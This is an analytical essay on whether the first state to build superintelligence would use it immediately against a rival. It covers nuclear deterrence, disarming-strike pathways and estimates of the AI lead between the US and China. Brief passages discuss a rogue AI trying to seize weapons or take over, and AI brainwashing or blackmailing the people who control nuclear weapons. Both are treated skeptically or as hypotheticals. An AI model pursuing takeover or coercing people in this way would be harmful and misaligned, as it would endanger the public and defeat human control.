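# Would the first country with decisive AI use it at once? First-mover incentives and the "bloodless regime change" argument

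## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several writers on AI expect that the first state to build one would gain an advantage over other states like the one the United States had in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs. That state (the first mover) could use the advantage while it lasted, or hold back while its main competitor (the rival) built a superintelligence too. According to the first-mover argument, the incentives favour using the advantage soon. In one version of the argument, the first mover might even replace the rival's government without killing anyone.

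That version comes from Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. *AI 2027* is a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, written as a story. In it, AI systems speed up AI research and reach superintelligence about a year later. One of the endings includes a coup in China. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and his post lists how the work changed his views.

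### What Alexander wrote

The first two of the argument's four short paragraphs are about nuclear weapons. If America has them and will use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. If Russia learns that America will have the bomb next year, it can surrender or gamble on destroying the programme. If America already has the bomb and knows Russia will have it next year, it can attack and win, or let its advantage lapse and live through the whole Cold War. Alexander mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, and writes that America refrained "because we weren't psychos, but the logic is sound."

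He then applies the same logic to superintelligence, which, if it is possible, would be decisive in the same sense as the bomb. Its user need not be a psycho, since "maybe you can use it to cause a bloodless regime change." So whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it "right away", and whoever is on track to come second has a strong incentive to stop them. In his example, America is three months ahead of China, and China has to decide whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, perhaps strike American data centres. The best case is that both sides see this coming and make a deal, maybe for a joint international AI effort. He leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

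Most of this is tentative. Alexander qualifies the superintelligence with an "if", the bloodless route with a "maybe" and the strikes with a question mark, and he names no method of regime change. He also warns that the opinions in the post are his alone and that the rest of the team does not necessarily endorse them. But he draws the inference without hedging, using the phrases "the logic is sound" and "strong incentive". The passage is one writer's summary of a lesson he drew from a scenario rather than a worked-out theory, and a gap in it may only be something he left out of a blog post.

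### Five premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first mover a decisive advantage over the rival.
2. The advantage is temporary, because the rival will soon have a superintelligence too.
3. So acting now beats waiting.
4. A bloodless route exists, and it removes the moral and political cost of acting.
5. The rival foresees all this and acts first.

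The fifth step is firmer here than in Alexander's own wording, since his rival might also submit or negotiate.

The conclusion that the first mover has a strong incentive to act at once depends on premises 1 to 3. If the capability is not decisive, there is nothing to gain by rushing. If the first mover expects to stay ahead for good, it loses little by waiting. Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, although it begins with "so". A decisive but temporary advantage may not be worth using if acting would do enough harm or carry enough risk, and if life alongside an equal rival is tolerable. In the nuclear case, waiting led to the Cold War, and both superpowers lived through decades of it. Alexander's only argument for premise 3 is the nuclear comparison.

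The conclusion does not logically require premise 4, and von Neumann reached it without that premise, with bombs in mind. Alexander includes the premise because he has just reported that the one state to have had such an advantage did not press it, which he attributes to its leaders' decency. If decency is what restrains a first mover, a harmless method would remove the restraint. His prediction relies rather heavily on premise 4. Without it, the incentive remains, but the only historical case in the passage is a government that had the incentive and held back.

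Whether the regime change is bloodless matters much less to the rival. A government that expects to lose power has reason to resist whether or not anyone dies, so premise 5 can hold even if premise 4 is false. Premise 5 also doesn't require premise 1 to be true, only that the rival believes it. Fear affects the first mover too, since it has one more reason to hurry if it expects an attack on its data centres.

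The argument also works only if someone controls the AI and can decide on behalf of a state, an assumption that is not on the list. Alexander writes about what "you" would do if "you" got superintelligence first, and "you" covers the company that trained the system, the government above that company and, in effect, the system itself.

### The vocabulary of timing and force

Premises 1 and 2 depend on two lengths of time. The lead is how far ahead of the rival the first mover is, which writers usually measure in months. Breakout time is how long the first mover needs to turn its better AI into usable power over the rival. Acting at once can succeed only if the breakout time is shorter than the lead. Alexander gives no breakout time, but he reports the team's view that superintelligences could convert an economy to new production in about one year, compared with about three for the United States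 in the Second World War. He is sceptical that it could happen that fast. With a three-month lead, his first mover could not wait for new factories and would have to rely on whatever a data centre full of superintelligences can do in an otherwise unchanged world.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. It is the main reason for thinking that a few months could matter so much, because the leader may be far along in it when the follower is only starting. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader pulls further ahead. Amodei presents this as a danger, but it also gives a reason to doubt premise 2, since a leader whose lead is growing has less reason to act at once.

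In Alexander's opening example, Russia has no bomb. A rival today may well have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that this restrains even the stronger side, because the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do so. The paper concludes that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and brought a leap in military capability too abrupt for other states to match.

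Three further terms describe ways of using force or threats, and the debate often mixes them up.

- **Preventive action** means attacking or sabotaging now because the balance of power is going to get worse. A man who cuts down his neighbour's sapling, because in fifteen years it will shade his garden, acts preventively.
- **Pre-emptive action** means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. Someone in a bar who sees a fist draw back, and swings first, acts pre-emptively.
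- **Compellence** means using threats to make an opponent do something. A parent who switches off the wifi until the homework is done is compelling. A parent who says "hit your brother and you lose your phone" is deterring, which means using a threat to stop someone from acting.

A first mover that acts because its lead is running out acts preventively, as does a rival that bombs a data centre because it expects to be helpless next year. Katzke and Futerman call the rival's strike "preemptive" because it comes before the superintelligence exists, but by the usual distinction its motive makes it preventive. The distinction is less clear if everyone accepts premise 3, because a rival that expects the first mover to use its system on the day it works will treat the last stage of development as a sign of imminent attack. Compellence bears on premise 4, because a government that gives in to a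 threat may fall without bloodshed, though only as long as the threat succeeds.

Alexander's hoped-for deal faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party cannot credibly promise to keep it once that party is stronger. With a three-month lead over China, America could promise never to use superintelligence against the Chinese government, but China would have to ask what would hold America to that promise later. One proposed alternative to promises is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

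### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined Alexander's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's (2014) notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7*, give the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination." This is a higher bar than in Alexander's nuclear example, where the stronger side wins any conflict it enters. The United States in 1946 may have been strong enough to win its wars but not to dominate the world.

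Bostrom also separated two questions that the first-mover argument combines. The first is whether any project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the second is whether it will use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single global decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. According to Grace's summary, he thought a superintelligence with such an advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. So Bostrom, who supplied the argument's central term, did not assume that whoever held the advantage would use it. In a guest passage in the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that any project would gain such an advantage, since new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate.

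Two essays in 2024 brought the idea from philosophy into policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't," which is about the strongest form of premise 1.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei recommends an "entente strategy", which he calls his "current guess". A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, denies its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment, and gains a clear lead, "even just a temporary one". It then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for countries that support the coalition. The aim is that its opponents eventually find themselves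 better off taking the bargain than competing. If all goes well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

Amodei has since restated both halves of the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes using such a gap to build a coalition of sovereign states that is well placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, which is much milder than the image implies.

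Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the subject at Convergence Analysis, equates Amodei's military superiority and Aschenbrenner's dominance with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. This seems unjustified, at least for Amodei, because an advantage that leads opponents to prefer a bargain can fall well short of world domination.

Amodei comes near premise 4 in places. He imagines AI that dictators cannot block or censor and that gives every dissident the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, finds his strategy new because it combines offering autocracies the benefits of AI so that they stop competing with then using the same AI to defeat their censorship. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also favours helping democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and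 degrade autocracies from the inside". But he expects the contest over free information to be long and does not think victory is assured, which is quite different from a first mover changing a government "right away".

### Prediction and advice

Predicting that a first mover would feel pressure to use decisive AI is different from advising it to do so. Either the prediction or the advice can be right without the other, because a government can feel strongly drawn to a terrible decision or can ignore a good one.

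Alexander's passage is a prediction about incentives, and his later writing makes it hard to read as a recommendation. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he backs a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly and move AI chips into data centres that each can inspect. He says it feels like "our best hope to do something actually good."

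Amodei advises obtaining superiority and bargaining from it. He does not recommend a strike. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI "carefully and within limits", partly because they too might abuse it. Anyone who cites him in support of immediate use is drawing a conclusion that he does not.

Mateusz divides the case for racing to build a decisive AI into four claims: such an AI is possible, American possession of it would be good, the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, and racing remains the best policy once other countries react. Advocates usually argue for the fourth and take the other three for granted. Even together, the four claims support only building the AI and leave open whether to use it on the day it works. Mateusz finds that most advocates of racing do not discuss what the winner should do.

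Critics also move from what a state should do to what it will do. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. If he is right, Washington has a reason not to follow the strategy, but that is little evidence of whether it will. Katzke and Futerman are more careful, since they say openly that they assume a decisive advantage and rational states rather than argue for them. Their warning that China or Russia might attack first depends on those assumptions, so it is not evidence that the advantage would be real.

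They also show how advice can alter the prediction. They argue that Amodei's published call for military superiority and an "eternal 1991" gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security. Before the capability exists, a rival will read such essays because it has little else to help it guess what a first mover would do.

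## Test whether the capability would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival

In Alexander's nuclear example, America wins every conflict because its rival has no bomb to retaliate with. A first mover today would probably face a nuclear-armed rival, since China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands. Premise 1, that superintelligence would be decisive, therefore has to mean that it would both beat the rival's army and prevent the rival from destroying the first mover's cities while losing.

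### Why retaliation is the test

James Fearon explains the difference nuclear weapons make in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could ruin the country behind it. A nuclear state can ruin its enemy's country even while its own army is losing. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Even so, the United States cannot safely invade, and its superiority has not made the Kim family give up its nuclear programme.

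Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can outbid the side that is stronger. So a rival that can still destroy cities may give way over a marginal piece of territory, but it can refuse any demand it cares enough about. Alexander's "regime change" is about the worst demand to make in such a crisis, because a government told to give up power has everything to lose, while the first mover is trying to improve a position that is already good.

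Katzke and Futerman count an advantage as decisive only if it defeats nuclear retaliation. By their definition, if deterrence still works once the superintelligence exists, the advantage is not decisive, however abrupt the leap in other military capabilities.

An advantage that does not disarm the rival may be worth little. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the arguments of theorists who want the United States to seek a technologically or numerically superior arsenal so that it can compel other nuclear states. If Preble and Ruiz are right, an AI that merely gave the first mover better weapons would not give it the power Alexander has in mind.

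In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives a state a negligible chance of failing, from an overwhelming one, which also keeps its losses negligible. A first mover that was sure to defeat China but might lose Los Angeles would have only a decisive advantage. Alexander's argument seems to need an overwhelming one, because his first mover is not a psychopath and would presumably want to avoid losing Los Angeles.

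Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that retaliation deters only while the rival's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, they still have weapons to launch, and the strike would do damage that the attacker cares about. Each proposed way around deterrence tries to remove one of these conditions.

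### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To destroy an arsenal before anyone can use it, the attacker has to know where all of it is at the same moment. Unlike silos, submarines move, and Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels and under bridges. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained the difficulties in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The search area for submarines is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels through it but arrives distorted and mixed with shipping noise, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

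To solve this, AI would have to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites into a continuous track of every vessel. This would also require an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, are the best-known proponents of the view that better sensors and more accurate missiles are making a disarming strike realistic. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and surveillance, counters with critics' observation that hiders have historically adapted faster than hunters expected. Pimpale's view is closer to that of Lieber and Press. He thinks that dense constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, which underwater drones would then follow, and that the same radar could find the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

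Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A navy can jam signals or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that a government worried about its missile submarines being detected at sea could put them in a large lake, such as Baikal or Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who worked through many such moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

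Submarines have not always been able to stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Submarines could become easier to track again. But one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would fail even if it found nearly all of a rival's submarines.

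### Near-perfect missile defence

The attacker could instead shoot down some missiles after launch. A missile shield would have to stop practically everything if used alone, but much less if combined with a first strike. This is why Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, treats missile defence as what makes the scheme viable. Present systems are far from good enough. By his count, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

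*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) bases its case on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each weapon the other side adds. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes bankrupt first. If only the defender had AI that did most of the design, testing and paperwork, its interceptor might cost $100,000, and the missile builder would go bankrupt first.

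There is little evidence that costs would fall that far. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. Even if AI made both free, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now. He expects savings in that remainder too, since some of it pays for engineers and for components whose price is mostly testing. But the tenfold reduction he forecasts for the mid-2030s would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to the price of a $1 million missile. His example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold reduction. Matching the missile's price may be enough if a first strike has already removed most of the missiles.

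Fearon thinks that perfect defence is even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. The rival can add decoys, or missiles that change course at random. It can also turn to weapons other than missiles. Partly because of American missile defence, Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield would not stop. The rival could even hide weapons in advance, close to where it may want to use them. Fearon cannot see how any AI could guarantee to find them all, or even estimate its chances of doing so.

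### Disrupting command and control

A third approach is to block the order to launch. An AI would have to get into networks that the rival has isolated, or remove everyone with authority to launch, and defeat the back-up channels at the same time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. Pimpale is more cautious here than on satellites. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but he thinks AI that is good at finding software flaws might confuse or delay them.

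Most of the countermeasures are mundane. States already keep much of this equipment off outside networks, and Fearon expects them to do so more rigorously as the threat grows. For links that must use radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. Deputies and spare communication systems make it hard to silence a whole government. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, a LessWrong essay that takes the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, estimates that an attack on the leadership would realistically block decisions for minutes or hours.

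Disabling a rival's communications network has a serious limit, because it does not remove the nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy them or topple the government before the rival restored contact. Some governments would also prepare for losing contact with their forces. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and a frightened rival could build something similar. This would be an effective countermeasure, but a terrible one because a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

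### Weapons nobody has foreseen

All of this concerns technology that people can already describe, but a superintelligence might invent something else. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop "superweapons" and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that anyone can rule out such weapons, though they do not predict them. They write that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

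Fearon calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if an AI may have any power that physics permits, there is no defence or policy worth discussing. His one large concession is that he is not sure what could be done if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's top five problems by then.

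It is hard to prepare for a weapon that nobody can describe, except perhaps by keeping several very different kinds of deterrent. But the leading country would still have to build the weapon before its rival caught up, and the weapon would have to work the first time. Pimpale adds that an early superintelligence would probably reach technologies people already foresee before it reached unimagined ones. The atomic bomb was foreseen in this sense, since H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel. The gorilla comparison is a reason for uncertainty, which does little to support the claim that the first mover would win. The Modern War Institute article also quotes a report that likens sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, but the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain, as a nuclear-armed rival could strike back at the first mover.

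### Fearon's case and the reply to it

Fearon intends his conclusion to hold for superintelligence too. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) loosely, for anything from present systems to ones that vastly exceed human abilities. His argument is about limits that more intelligence does not remove. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the plan, because it lacks the detailed physical information needed to work out how the coin will land. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps all going right, in a situation that happens once. The defender can add decoys and hiding places for less than it costs to see through them. And a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, budgets and training before an army can use it.

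He relies partly on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be a problem that no computer, however good, could solve in practice. Even if Geist is wrong, the attacker is at a disadvantage because nearly everything has to work, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive the attack.

Fearon says a successful disarming strike is "not likely" and calls several of his judgments guesses. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, but he expects the threatened state to respond. This expectation is the weakest part of his case, because a response takes time and money, and the state responding would have the worse AI.

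Pimpale's 2026 article is the best reply to Fearon, although it does not mention him. He argues that the ruinous expense of a disarming strike has protected everyone so far, but that none of its requirements is physically impossible. A large AI lead would make those requirements cheaper for the leader only. The rival could dig more silos, but might pay more for each one than the leader would pay to defeat it. The rival could also design countermeasures, but the leader would answer them faster than the rival could produce new ones.

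*Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* takes a middle position that seems about right. It considers a first strike unlikely to succeed on its own, partly because camouflage and decoys are so cheap, but somewhat more likely to succeed when combined with missile defence. It mainly argues that deterrence gives states time to adapt. Nuclear weapons have improved in small steps, which left rivals time to protect their forces. Had the United States acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike. A state with some AI of its own can use the time to diversify its arsenal, but a state with none eventually loses.

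The reply changes the question from whether deterrence would fail to how long it would take to break, which does little to support Alexander's argument. Pimpale estimates a breakout time of two to five years, starting once the leader is far enough ahead, but Alexander's first mover is only three months ahead. Pimpale does not assume superintelligence, so a stronger system might be quicker, but he also notes that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run physical experiments. On his figures, a country would have to stay ahead for years to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and one that expected to keep its lead that long would have less reason to hurry. However, Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to respond, could "really change the calculus".

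### Questions to put to any proposed pathway

Claims about decisive weapons tend to be vague. Pimpale makes them more specific by asking, for each pathway, how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long breakout would take and what would counter it.

The answers differ by capability. The United States and China could build orbital missile defence, but perhaps nobody else could. It needs rockets and factories, takes years, and is visible to everyone as it goes up. A cyberattack on command networks needs little beyond computers and a good enough AI, so a company or a rogue employee might try it. It could be over quickly, but it stops working once the target finds the flaw it exploits. Nobody can say what materials an unforeseen weapon would need, how long it would take, or what could counter it, so it is fair to give it less weight in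 planning than its advocates do.

Pimpale also separates public capabilities from covert ones. A state can reveal a public capability and still use it, so the threat alone may persuade a rival that it has lost and should give in. A covert capability is useless once the target knows about it, so its owner has to use it to gain anything. A bloodless outcome is therefore far easier to imagine with a public capability, but public capabilities are slow to build, which gives the rival time to respond. The quick, covert ones end in an attack, and Pimpale expects tens of thousands of deaths even with very accurate, low-yield warheads.

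*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) makes a related argument about a rogue AI trying to conquer humans. The AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or induce armed forces to stand down. Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, thinks no single obstacle is insurmountable, but the chance of overcoming all of them is small. His company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid.

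Only some of this applies to a state. A first mover already has an army and people willing to run it, so it does not need anyone to hand over weapons by mistake. But its AI would still face a rival whose equipment is mostly offline and depend on institutions that change slowly. Some US cavalry units rode horses into the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019. Steckler mentions the disks as an example of backwardness, but outdated equipment is also a fairly good defence against hacking.

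He multiplies the probabilities of unlikely steps, which counts against any one plan. But a superintelligence could consider many plans and would need only one to work. Pimpale lists eight candidate pathways, including cyberweapons and nanotechnology. Against a nuclear-armed rival, however, all of them have to deal with the same surviving warheads.

### A hundred warheads

Suppose the rival has 100 warheads built to survive an attack, and the first mover has a 99% chance of neutralising each one, by whatever means, independently of the rest. The chance of neutralising all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. To have a 99% chance that none survives, the first mover needs about a 99.99% chance against each one, which means a failure rate of one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred.

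Two imperfect layers can reach that figure. If a first strike neutralises 99% of the warheads and missile defence stops 99% of the rest, together they stop 99.99%. The arithmetic supports Pimpale's emphasis on missile defence, provided that the two layers fail independently.

Much also depends on the losses the first mover would accept. If it has a 99% chance of eliminating each warhead, the chance that no more than two survive is about 92%, so a ruler prepared to lose two cities faces far better odds than one who will not lose any. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* notes that a democratic United States would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian government might have fewer qualms.

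The example's least realistic assumption is that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. All the warheads on a submarine survive or sink together, and one flaw in a command network might disable everything that depends on it. In the extreme case, where all 100 warheads survive or are destroyed together, the chance that none survives rises from 37% to 99%. That helps the attacker, but in the remaining 1% of cases all 100 survive. The average number of survivors is still one, but the worst outcome has gone from losing a few cities to losing the country.

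Shared causes can also work against the attacker. Suppose its success rate is 99.99% per warhead if its plan is sound, but there is a 5% chance that the plan rests on a mistake, such as sensors that have been following decoys. Its chance of complete success is then about 94%, and improving the rate per warhead cannot raise that above 95%. A strike on the first targets may also warn the crews of the others.

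The first mover mostly cannot measure these probabilities. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is no worse than one in ten thousand, it would need roughly 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. It can test a missile or a sensor many times, and it can try its software on a copy of the rival's network if its spies have copied the network correctly. But it cannot rehearse the complete attack on the real arsenal without starting the war. Fearon contrasts this with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its faults show up. A simulation would help only to the extent that its assumptions about the rival's secrets were true, and the attacker most needs to check those assumptions.

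A country could therefore be able to win without knowing it. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Even if the system were right, the president might not believe it, because he would have only its output to go on. According to Pimpale, many Americans in the 1980s thought their country was again close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A secret 1983 study found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not try. Its leaders may have had other reasons for restraint, but they would have risked losing a city if those assumptions were wrong. A first mover might have a decisive weapon on the first day but need months to convince itself, and its lead would shrink during those months.

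## Estimate how long the lead would last

In Alexander's example, the first mover is three months ahead. Whether that is a long time depends on how much the first mover has to do. If its breakout time is one month, it can spend two months deciding and still finish by the time the rival catches up. If its breakout time is two years, the rival will have a comparable system when the first mover is an eighth of the way through.

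The argument therefore works only for a fairly narrow range of leads. The longest the first mover can wait is the lead minus the breakout time. If that difference is negative, the rival catches up before the breakout is complete and by then knows what the first mover was planning. If it is large, as with a ten-year lead and a one-year breakout time, the first mover could negotiate for most of a decade. Alexander's "right away" applies only when the difference is positive but small. A three-month lead is far too short for Pimpale's route through a nuclear deterrent, but it might be long enough for a cyberattack.

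The usable lead can also differ from the time the rival needs to build an equal system. The rival only needs an AI good enough to spoil the plan, perhaps by finding and repairing the software flaws that the first mover meant to exploit, and it may have one well before it has an equal system. But the rival also needs time to put its AI to work, which restores some of the first mover's lead. The first mover has to guess at all of this, and if its spies misjudge a secret project by three months, the error is as large as the whole lead.

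### How far apart developers are in 2026

Nobody can measure a lead in superintelligence yet. Researchers instead measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Most leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so this gap is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

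In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

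The gap in hacking skills seems to be larger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

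Newer results do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, trailed by six to seven months. AISI also tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with its American counterpart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still well behind the leading American models.

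### What "months behind" leaves out

These figures measure how far open models have lagged in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal page by yaroslavvb, calculates the lag by taking an open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one popular index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and the calculation doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach that. AISI similarly warns that its four-to-seven-month figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had seen.

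Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be seven or eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower those models' scores.

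The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the gap between China and America, because a Chinese developer could keep its best model closed. This made little difference in spring 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored nearly 152. Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because all these estimates depend on release dates and a company that built a decisive system might well not release it. The true gap could be several months longer than the published one, or shorter if Chinese companies hold back more than American ones.

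The main limitation of these figures is that they compare single models on tests. They don't measure military power, which also depends on how many copies each country can run and whether its armed forces use them. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about capabilities other than cyber, and its simulated networks have no defenders fighting back. A country that is six months behind at attacking software might be years behind at building interceptors, or years ahead. A rival with a trailing model could still attack software. Epoch AI reported in late October that one such model, GLM-5.3, had turned published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

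### What widens a lead and what closes it

An intelligence explosion is the main reason to expect a lead to widen. Computing power matters too, since a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally efficient model, or ten times as many experiments. Money widens a lead more slowly. A leader can sell its AI and spend the proceeds on data centres, and it can attract talent and investors more easily. It can also lobby for rules that hold back competitors.

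The follower has an advantage too, because copying is easier than discovering. It can steal a design, read the leader's published methods, or train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models on the hardest cyber tests. If so, distillation closes the gap less on difficult skills than on common ones. A follower with fewer chips may also make up for some of the shortage by using models that are cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the comparable closed model cost $15.17.

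Slow deployment usually gives the follower time to catch up, and the follower could also deploy faster than the leader. In his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, points out that Britain's lead in machinery eroded despite its efforts to keep the technology at home. He also thinks China's capacity to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale might give it an advantage even without the best models. America could then lead in AI research while China led in using AI, so there would be no single lead to measure.

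### The older dispute about gradual progress

Writers on AI argued about leads well before there were any monthly estimates. Paul Christiano, who doubted that any single project would pull far ahead, expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted that forecast but argued that progress at that pace could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered the world. At the faster pace, he argued, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and leads of that length are common in technology.

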